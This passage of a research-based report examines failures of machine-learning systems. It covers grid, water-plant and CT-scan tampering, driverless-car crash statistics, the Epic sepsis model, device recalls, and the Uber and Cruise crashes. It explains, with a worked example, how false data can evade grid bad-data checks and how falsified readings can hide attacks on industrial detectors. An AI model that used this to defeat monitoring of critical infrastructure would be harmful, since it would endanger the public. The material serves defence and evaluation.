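Alber and colleagues instead compared their models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. NYU Langone reports that this check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The paper also gives an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one alarm in five was false, and the proportion would be higher in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. This kind of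 check works whether the bad data came from an attacker or an honest mistake, but only for statements that the database covers, and there is no such database for pedestrian detection.

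## Falsified measurements: experiments in power grids, factories and medical imaging

An attacker can also falsify the measurements a trained model receives, without altering its training data. Physically plausible false readings can mislead conventional software and human experts as well.

### State estimation in power grids

A power grid's control centre collects readings from meters in substations, and its software combines them into an estimate of the state of the whole grid. Operators use the estimate to set the output of generators and to check whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker could falsify this estimate without setting off the standard check for bad data. They used a simplified linear model of the grid:

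z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings and e is the list of their errors. The n state variables in x are voltage angles, which determine how power flows between places. The matrix H comes from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are normally more meters than state variables, so the readings partly duplicate each other. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual:

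‖z − Hx̂‖

This is the overall mismatch between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If it exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data.

Suppose three substations form a triangle. One is the reference, with angle zero, and the others have angles x₁ and x₂. In suitable units, the meter on each line reads the difference between the angles at the line's ends, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If x = (0.3, 0.1), accurate meters read 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the residual is zero.

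If an attacker adds 0.1 to the first meter's reading alone, the three readings become 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. No state fits them exactly, because 0.4 − 0.1 is not 0.2. The best fit is about (0.37, 0.13), which leaves a residual of 0.058. This exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the software would report bad data.

Now suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c = (0.1, 0). They add

a = Hc = (0.1, 0, 0.1)

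and the readings become 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. These fit the false state (0.4, 0.1) perfectly, so the residual is still zero. The same thing happens when the meters have ordinary errors. Adding Hc to the readings moves the estimate by exactly c, and the new residual is

‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The attacker can make c as large as they like without changing the residual.

### What the attacker needs

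The attacker has to change the readings of several meters consistently. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses (connection points) and 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker needed to change only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one state variable. So few are enough because the angle at one bus affects only the meters at that bus, at its neighbours and on the lines between them.

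The attacker also has to know H. The 2009 paper suggests breaking into the control centre to get it. In the journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) were more cautious about how practical the attack is. The grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might notice something wrong, and the linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids. An intruder already in the control centre might also find simpler ways to do harm. The proof is therefore better evidence of a gap in the residual test than of a likely attack.

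### Learned detectors and an attacker who adapts

More recent attacks do not require H. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 300-bus grid using a year of hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator. Only 87 buses had sensors, and the attacker controlled 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of them. The attacker knew neither the grid's layout nor how the detectors worked. A generative network learned from past readings how power and voltage vary together, then produced false readings that roughly followed the same relationships.

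The researchers tested this attack and seven earlier ones against ten learned detectors, all trained on examples of the eight attacks. They set each detector to raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal hours. On average, the detectors missed the new attack 84% of the time and the most evasive earlier attack 57% of the time. The attacker did not need many sensors, since the detectors missed 82% of attacks using 9 sensors and 78% of those using all 87.

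Detectors that also checked the readings against the power flow equations did much better against the earlier attacks. One type of network missed the most evasive earlier attack 90% of the time without this check and 12% of the time with it. The best detector missed the seven earlier attacks only about 2% of the time, based on its published averages, but missed the new one 74% of the time.

These rates are for single hours, and a real attack might last longer. If each hour were independent, the average detector would raise about four alarms during a day-long attack, and almost certainly at least one. But it would also raise about 1.3 false alarms on a normal day, so operators would have to distinguish four alarms a day from about one.

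The attack distorted the demand estimates for individual buses by amounts that added up to 22% of total demand. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the total may look normal even when the pattern across the grid is wrong. The harm would depend on how operators used the estimates.

Attackers can falsify demand forecasts with less access. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang altered only the temperatures that forecasting models took from online weather services. They could push the demand forecast up or down without knowing the model or the grid.

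Learned detectors can also fail when the grid's layout changes. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, found that a detector trained on raw readings collapsed after such a change. A rule that they learned from the size of the residual on one layout still worked on others. Its average F1 score stayed above 0.98 on four grids of 14 to 118 buses. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks detected:

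F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rule is meant for attacks that a neural network generates. Real meters have random errors, and *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for generated readings that lack them. But an attacker who knows H can add Hc to the genuine readings, which keeps their random errors. In the linear model this leaves the residual unchanged, so no rule that uses only the residual can detect the attack.

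### Reconstruction error in water plants

Engineers rarely have a model of a factory or water plant as precise as H, so they often train a network on normal operation instead. An autoencoder compresses the n sensor readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild them. Its reconstruction error is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value of reading xᵢ. If a tank normally fills while its pump runs, the network will rebuild "pump on, level falling" badly. The detector raises an alarm if the error stays high for long enough.

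Researchers often test such detectors on data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It purifies about five gallons a minute in six stages. The main dataset contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators, taken every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven of those days, and 36 attacks took place over the other four.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested whether an attacker who was already disrupting a plant could hide it by falsifying the readings sent to the detector. They used data from WADI, a physical water distribution testbed, and from a simulated water network called BATADAL. The table shows recall, here the share of time under attack that the detector flagged:

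| What the attacker does | Simulated network (43 variables) | Physical testbed (82 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replays old normal readings on every sensor | 0% | 7% |
| Replays them on one controller's sensors | 36% | 64% |
| Knows the detector, alters one controller's sensors | 34% | 12% |
| Does not know the detector, alters one controller's sensors | 34% | 36% |

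Replaying old readings works well if the attacker controls every sensor. If they control only a few, the old readings may contradict the genuine ones from the rest of the plant. The attacker who knew the detector avoided this by searching for changes that lowered the reconstruction error. Altering 4 of the 82 readings cut recall from 68% to 12%. The attacker who did not know the detector trained their own autoencoder on normal data and used it to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones. This took about five milliseconds, which is fast enough for a plant that reports every second.

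Erba and colleagues also ran the attacks live on the physical testbed. The detector caught four of five disruptions when they were not concealed and none when they were. However, the researchers only simulated falsifying the readings, and they gave the attacker control of every sensor, which is harder to get in a plant with several separate controllers.

According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on SWaT from a detector by altering the readings of an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors it monitored.

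Some detectors fail against much cruder falsification. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four detectors that do not use deep learning. One, PASAD, looks for changes in the pattern of a single sensor's readings over time. On a SWaT tank-level sensor, its recall fell from 63% to 6% when the attacker reported a constant value, which a person would probably notice.

The only detector to withstand both constant values and random noise compared the readings of three sensors with one another and with the same sensors' readings from 100 time steps earlier. When the researchers removed either comparison, the detector's recall fell to zero against at least one simple falsification. With both comparisons, it caught 77% of attacks when the attacker replayed old readings on two of the three sensors, but none when the attacker replayed them on all three. The data came from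 a simulator, so the detector may perform less well with real sensors.

### Doubts about SWaT and its scores

Many published detectors score highly on SWaT, but the scores are a poor guide to how well the detectors would protect a plant. *SoK*, a review of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, points out that each of SWaT's 36 attacks happens only once and a single long attack makes up 63% of the attack data. A detector that missed that attack but caught all the others in full would have a recall of 37%.

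Point adjustment, a common scoring method, makes the problem worse by counting a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. Suppose a detector ignores the sensors and flags a random 1% of seconds. It has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one second of a ten-minute attack, and is then credited with detecting all 600. Attacks take up about 12% of the SWaT test data, so its adjusted precision would be about 93% and its F1 score about 0.96.

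Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found the same thing in practice. With point adjustment, random guessing scored 0.963 on SWaT, higher than any of the seven published detectors they tested. Without it, random guessing scored 0.218, the best published detector scored 0.810, and principal component analysis, a simple linear method, scored 0.833. They argue that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark. *SRLR* (2025) reports the same effect outside water plants, in a test on power-grid frequency control where two detectors scored 0.72 and 0.75 without point adjustment and 0.99 with it.

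A detector with a very high F1 score can still raise many false alarms. *ASTRO* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.99 on SWaT, but its detector also raised about 20,000 false alarms in 496,800 seconds of normal operation, or nearly an hour of false alarms a day.

These problems weaken claims that a detector works more than they weaken the concealment results, because Erba and colleagues used plain recall and compared each detector with itself before and after the attack.

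### Altered CT scans

In medicine, falsified data can mislead the doctor as well as the software. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) built a program that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. It cuts out a small cube of the scan, blanks the centre and uses a generative network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide the blur left by resizing, blends the result with the original tissue and puts the cube back. The program needs no human help, so it could run as malware inside a hospital.

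Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each examined 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Tumours had been added to 30 of the scans and removed from another 30, and the remaining 20 were unaltered. A cancer-screening model that had won a million-dollar competition also examined the scans.

| Scans | Radiologists' wrong diagnoses | Model's wrong diagnoses |
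|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Tumour removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Unaltered | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

The paper's results show that the model still found cancer in four of the scans with tumours removed, although the paper describes the model as completely fooled.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists were right 61% of the time about added tumours and 39% about removed ones, and they also called some real tumours fake. Cruder tampering, in which a program pasted in tumours from other scans, was easier to spot. One of the radiologists identified all ten of these fakes, but also labelled three of ten genuine scans as fake.

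These experiments are small, and three-quarters of the scans in the main trial were altered, far more than a radiologist would see in practice. A hospital might also have earlier scans or other tests that contradict the false image. The results are strong evidence that radiologists cannot be relied on to notice the tampering by eye, but they do not show how often it would lead to wrong treatment.

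Software may do better at spotting tampering. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compared eight methods and reported near-perfect accuracy for added and removed tumours. However, a detector trained on one program's forgeries may miss another's. Methods designed for photographs do not always work on medical scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried one that uses a camera's characteristic noise, but it did not work on their scans without modification because CT reconstruction changes the noise.

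### Consistency, redundancy and authentication

Checking readings against physical laws needs no new sensors and works well against careless attackers, but it can only show that the readings are possible, not that they are true. The residual test is one such check, and an attack of the form Hc passes it because the false readings match a state the grid could be in. A full replay also passes because the plant did produce those readings earlier.

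Extra measurements help only if the attacker cannot change them too. If engineers secure the first two meters in the three-substation example, any false state would change at least one of the secured readings, so the attacker can no longer add Hc. A fourth meter that the attacker could also alter would only give them one more reading to falsify. In the linear model, securing n meters whose readings determine the whole state is enough. For the 300-bus grid, that means about 299 of the 1,122 meters. Even then, an attacker could add errors small enough to stay below the threshold.

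Authentication protects data on the way from the sensor. A CT scanner can use a secret key to attach a digital signature to each scan, and the radiologist's software can check that the scan has not changed since. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already allows this, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital system use it. They tested one hospital's network and found that it did not encrypt scans in transit. The supplier, with more than 2,000 installations, told them that encryption was not common practice. Many industrial controllers are decades old and cannot authenticate their messages.

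A signature must also cover the time of the reading. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that changes when data arrive but not their values, so a signature on the value alone would still be valid. A signature also doesn't help if an attacker steals the key or interferes with the sensor itself, as with the false lidar echoes. Wrong readings from a badly calibrated thermometer will also have valid signatures, but a second thermometer in the same tank would reveal the error.

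## Records of deployed systems: crash rates, hospital validations and device recalls

Experiments show how a learned component can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. To measure that rate, researchers need a count of failures in service, a measure of use such as miles or patients, and a fair baseline. The best records of this kind come from driverless cars, and almost all of those records come from one company.

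### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's researchers, compares the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. It takes Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and the human rate from police records and traffic estimates. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

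Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Its published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, the true rate could be well above or below the observed rate. But even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be 85% below the human figure.

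One of the two corrections to the human figures is for unreported crashes. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows, although drivers probably fail to report some of those crashes too.

The second correction adjusts for location. Waymo's cars drive mostly in dense areas, where human drivers also crash more, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by its own mileage there. Another Waymo analysis, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, also adjusts for the cars' heavy use late at night. Human drivers with the same pattern of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Waymo's injury crash rate was 82% lower than that benchmark, with an interval of 77% to 88%.

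Waymo has a stake in these results. Outsiders cannot check its mileage, but it would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as that of human drivers. It also publishes the data others need to repeat the calculation. The choice of human benchmark is more open to dispute, so an outside analysis is valuable.

### The IIHS analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study began with 977 crash reports from all operators of highly automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. During that period, companies had to report even trivial contact, which human drivers often don't report. Waymo calculates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour.

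Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. After they excluded cases such as crashes on private property, 736 incidents remained, of which 159 passed this test. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of the 159. The researchers compared these 64 with police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
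|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The mix of cities does not explain the difference. Human drivers covering Waymo's mileage in each city would have had about 192 crashes in total. Waymo had 64, which is about 67% fewer.

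The result depends on subjective judgements about which reports to count, but those judgements would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. The team rejected 308 reports about driverless Waymos. Across all companies, 16% of rejected reports mentioned police involvement. If the same share of the 308 should have counted, Waymo would have had about 113 crashes, still 41% fewer than human drivers.

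In San Francisco, Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's figures put its injury crash rate there 90% below the human rate, while Teoh and colleagues put its rate for all reportable crashes only 35% below. The second estimate is based on 25 crashes and has a plausible range of 4% to 58%. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts, whereas the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo did not operate. Waymo's own injury crash rate would still be 47% below the IIHS benchmark, even though that comparison is harsh on Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that police might never record.

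Both analyses use an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can beat this average without being "safe". Both analyses also combine results from many software versions.

### The mix of crashes

Other companies do not publish enough mileage for outsiders to calculate their crash rates. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) therefore compared types of crash rather than rates. This method can cover every company but does not show whether automated cars crash more or less often.

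Jang used a language model to sort the reports, then compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, with a ratio of 0.23 to 0.46 across several definitions of a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

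Automated cars were also rear-ended much more often than they rear-ended other vehicles. Among human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one of each. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.12, or one strike for about every eight times another vehicle hit them. Abrupt braking could produce the same ratio by causing other drivers to run into them. The IIHS figures show no sign of this, since other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

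The companies write the crash reports themselves, and Jang found that their wording can mislead a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of these from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end ratio. Teoh and colleagues relied on the written descriptions to decide which car struck the other, so some of their results by crash type may make Waymo look better than it should.

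Injuries are harder to compare because about half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which left fewer people to hurt. Jang calculated that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human crashes cause an injury. Empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's safety advantage, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

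### Freeways and deaths

Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, and its driverless cars did not use them during the period that IIHS studied. The crash rates therefore do not show how safely the cars drive on freeways. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a later recall, issued after Waymos drove past freeway ramp closures into construction sites.

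Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it could hide danger the car creates for others. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which then broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

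The evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on injuries. IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance and have a one in three chance of having none.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, but its three crashes in the "serious injury or worse" category include any that were fatal. If all three were fatal, the record would be too short to show an advantage, because human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths alone.

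Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles needed to show that its death rate matches the 2013 US rate, but that calculation allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but only if the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for driverless cars and human drivers.

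### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have had less success with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built the model, which repeatedly calculates each patient's risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much evidence about its accuracy.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. An alert meant that the risk score had reached 6 at some point before sepsis began:

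| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight alerts was correct. Lowering the threshold would catch more cases but cause more false alarms, and staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore alerts. Doctors had also recognised many of the flagged cases themselves, and only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics.

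The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranked a random patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Part of the difference comes from different definitions of sepsis and its time of onset. A model can look accurate if a rise in its risk score counts as a correct prediction even after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered tests or treatment.

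Fahad Kamran, Donna Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions. Much of the model's information seems to have come from what doctors did once they already suspected sepsis.

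Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network and found that its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. It tended to do worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses.

Distribution shift in the patients can also change performance over time at a single hospital, with no change to the software. When Covid-19 arrived, many patients had fevers and breathing problems that resembled sepsis. Another team led by Andrew Wong (2021) counted alerts at 24 hospitals in the weeks before and after their first Covid cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020.

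A model with weak predictions can still help if staff respond well to it. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in an emergency department in which doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings for some patients but not others. Patients in the group with visible warnings received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. The trial tested the warnings together with the pharmacists' response, so it does not show how much the model's accuracy contributed.

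Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the news outlet STAT, the company changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. These changes address the main criticisms, but all the results above come from the original version. With local training, two hospitals may run different models under the same name, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model works at the other.

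### Recalls of medical devices

Epic's model reached hospitals without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA keeps a public record of recalls for cleared devices, and two research teams used this record to study whether devices with little clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7).

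Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 43 of 903 devices. They estimated that, at any given time, a device with missing information about clinical studies was about 39% more likely to have its first recall than a device with published studies (hazard ratio 1.39, interval 0.84 to 3.52). Their conclusion that missing information was associated with more recalls is stronger than this interval supports, because the interval also includes no difference and a slightly lower risk.

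The two measures are not the reason for the different results. When recalls are this rare, odds ratios and hazard ratios are usually close to each other. Several differences in design may matter more:

- Lee and colleagues asked whether a device had ever had a recall by November 2024. A device cleared in 2015 had nine years in which that could happen, while one cleared in 2024 had only months. They adjusted for whether clearance came before or after 2020, but not for the exact time. Ren and colleagues modelled the time from authorisation to recall, which deals with this directly.
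- Lee and colleagues looked for evidence of validation in FDA summaries. Ren and colleagues compared devices that lacked information about clinical studies with devices that had published studies. A device could fall into different groups in the two analyses.
- Ren and colleagues used a Bayesian model whose prior pulls weak effects towards zero. This guards against chance findings when there are many variables and only 43 recalled devices, but it can also shrink a real effect.

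A true ratio of about 2 would fit both intervals. Neither study can show that clinical testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that test their devices may also be more careful in other ways. Lee and colleagues found an even stronger association with company type, with the odds of a recall 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded manufacturers. Larger companies may sell more units and have better systems for finding faults, so a recall can reflect good monitoring as well as a bad product.

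A recall may also have nothing to do with machine learning. An MRI scanner that uses a learned model to sharpen images counts as an AI-enabled device, but its maker might recall it for a mechanical fault. FDA records for AI-enabled devices include recalls for a probe handle that could crack, low battery life, and grease that left marks on head scans. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. This category is the most likely to include failures of a learned component, but an ordinary programming mistake or a bad chemical test can also cause a wrong measurement.

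Poor models can also stay on the market without a recall. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls. A missed tumour may not come to light for years, and a hospital may blame the radiologist. The recall records do not include how many patients each device was used on, so researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

### Grid demand forecasts in abnormal periods

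Grid operators can check their forecasts much sooner, because they learn the true demand as it happens. A forecasting model typically uses the weather, the time, the day of the week and recent demand. In normal conditions, day-ahead forecasts for a large grid are usually within a few percent of actual demand.

The 2020 lockdowns changed how people used electricity without changing the weather or the calendar. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2020* reported that full lockdowns cut demand by 20% or more in several countries. The daily pattern changed too, as people got up later and offices stayed empty. Models trained on earlier years kept forecasting ordinary weekdays. David Obst, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude (2021) found that standard models performed poorly from the start of the French lockdown.

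Researchers tried two remedies, one of which was to give the model information about the change. In *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Yize Chen, Weiwei Yang and Baosen Zhang added data on people's movements and combined records from several regions, because no region had many days of lockdown to learn from. They reported errors less than a third as large as those of conventional methods.

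The other remedy was to let the model keep adjusting while in use. Obst and colleagues did this for France, and also used data from Italy, where the lockdown had begun earlier. Suppose a model forecasts demand of 100 units and a lockdown cuts it to 80. If the forecast is corrected each day by 30% of the latest error, the error falls from 20 units on the first day to 14 on the second and about 3 on the sixth. De Vilmarest and Goude later used adaptive models to win an international competition on forecasting demand after the first lockdowns.

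Adaptation can make forecasts worse, because the model responds to a temporary change in the same way as a lasting one. After a single unusual day with demand of 80, the same model would forecast 94 for the next day, even if demand had returned to 100.

Adaptation also does little for an event that lasts only a day or two. In December 2022, a storm brought a sudden, severe freeze to the eastern United States. The grid operator PJM underestimated peak demand on 23 December by more than 5%, while many power stations were failing in the cold. Its models had few past examples of such a sharp drop in temperature on a holiday weekend, and the peak passed before they could learn from the error.

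## Investigations of individual failures

Investigators reconstruct individual failures from sensor logs, video and interviews to learn why they happened, which crash rates and recall counts seldom reveal. One well-documented case is enough to establish that a mechanism exists, for instance that a car can detect a person in good time and still not brake. Investigators cannot tell from such cases how common the mechanism is, because they pick cases that ended badly and rarely know how many similar situations ended well.

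### The Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then about 110 metres away and could have stopped in less than 40 metres.

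Uber's self-driving software never identified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, "other" or a bicycle, and changed the label several times. After each change, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, even though she was walking steadily. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

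The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. The car could no longer stop in time, but hard braking would have reduced the impact speed. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act and had then slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 25 miles an hour instead of 39.

The reason lies in choices Uber's engineers had made about braking. To avoid false alarms, they had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response. They had also decided that the car should not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). They had switched off the Volvo's own automatic brakes while Uber's system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with those brakes on, the car avoided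 Herzberg in 17.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber had no formal safety plan and had cut its test crews from two people to one five months before the crash. Its test cars had already been in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, most of them minor. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona officials had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

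After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second delay before braking, and kept the Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on. A better classifier might have saved Herzberg, but so might any of these changes, which were much easier to make.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The driverless car hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it moved again to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

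The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for the company. It found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The serious errors came afterwards, when the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. According to Carrier Management (2024), the same analysis found that the software also no longer had the woman's location and had the wrong position for the car itself.

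Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because it clears the lane, but it is very dangerous when someone is under the car. STPA is well suited to finding this problem because analysts have to ask when each command would be dangerous. They could see that a car should not move off after a crash until it has ruled out a trapped person, even if they knew nothing about the inside of a neural network.

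In early communications with some regulators, Cruise reported that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but omitted that it had dragged her (Fortune, 2024). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission. On 7 November, Cruise recalled its software. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, the collision-detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

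The main reports on the case were not independent. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct, had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. Exponent also worked for Cruise, but its technical account is easier to believe because it was unfavourable to Cruise and matches the defect described in the recall.

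### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

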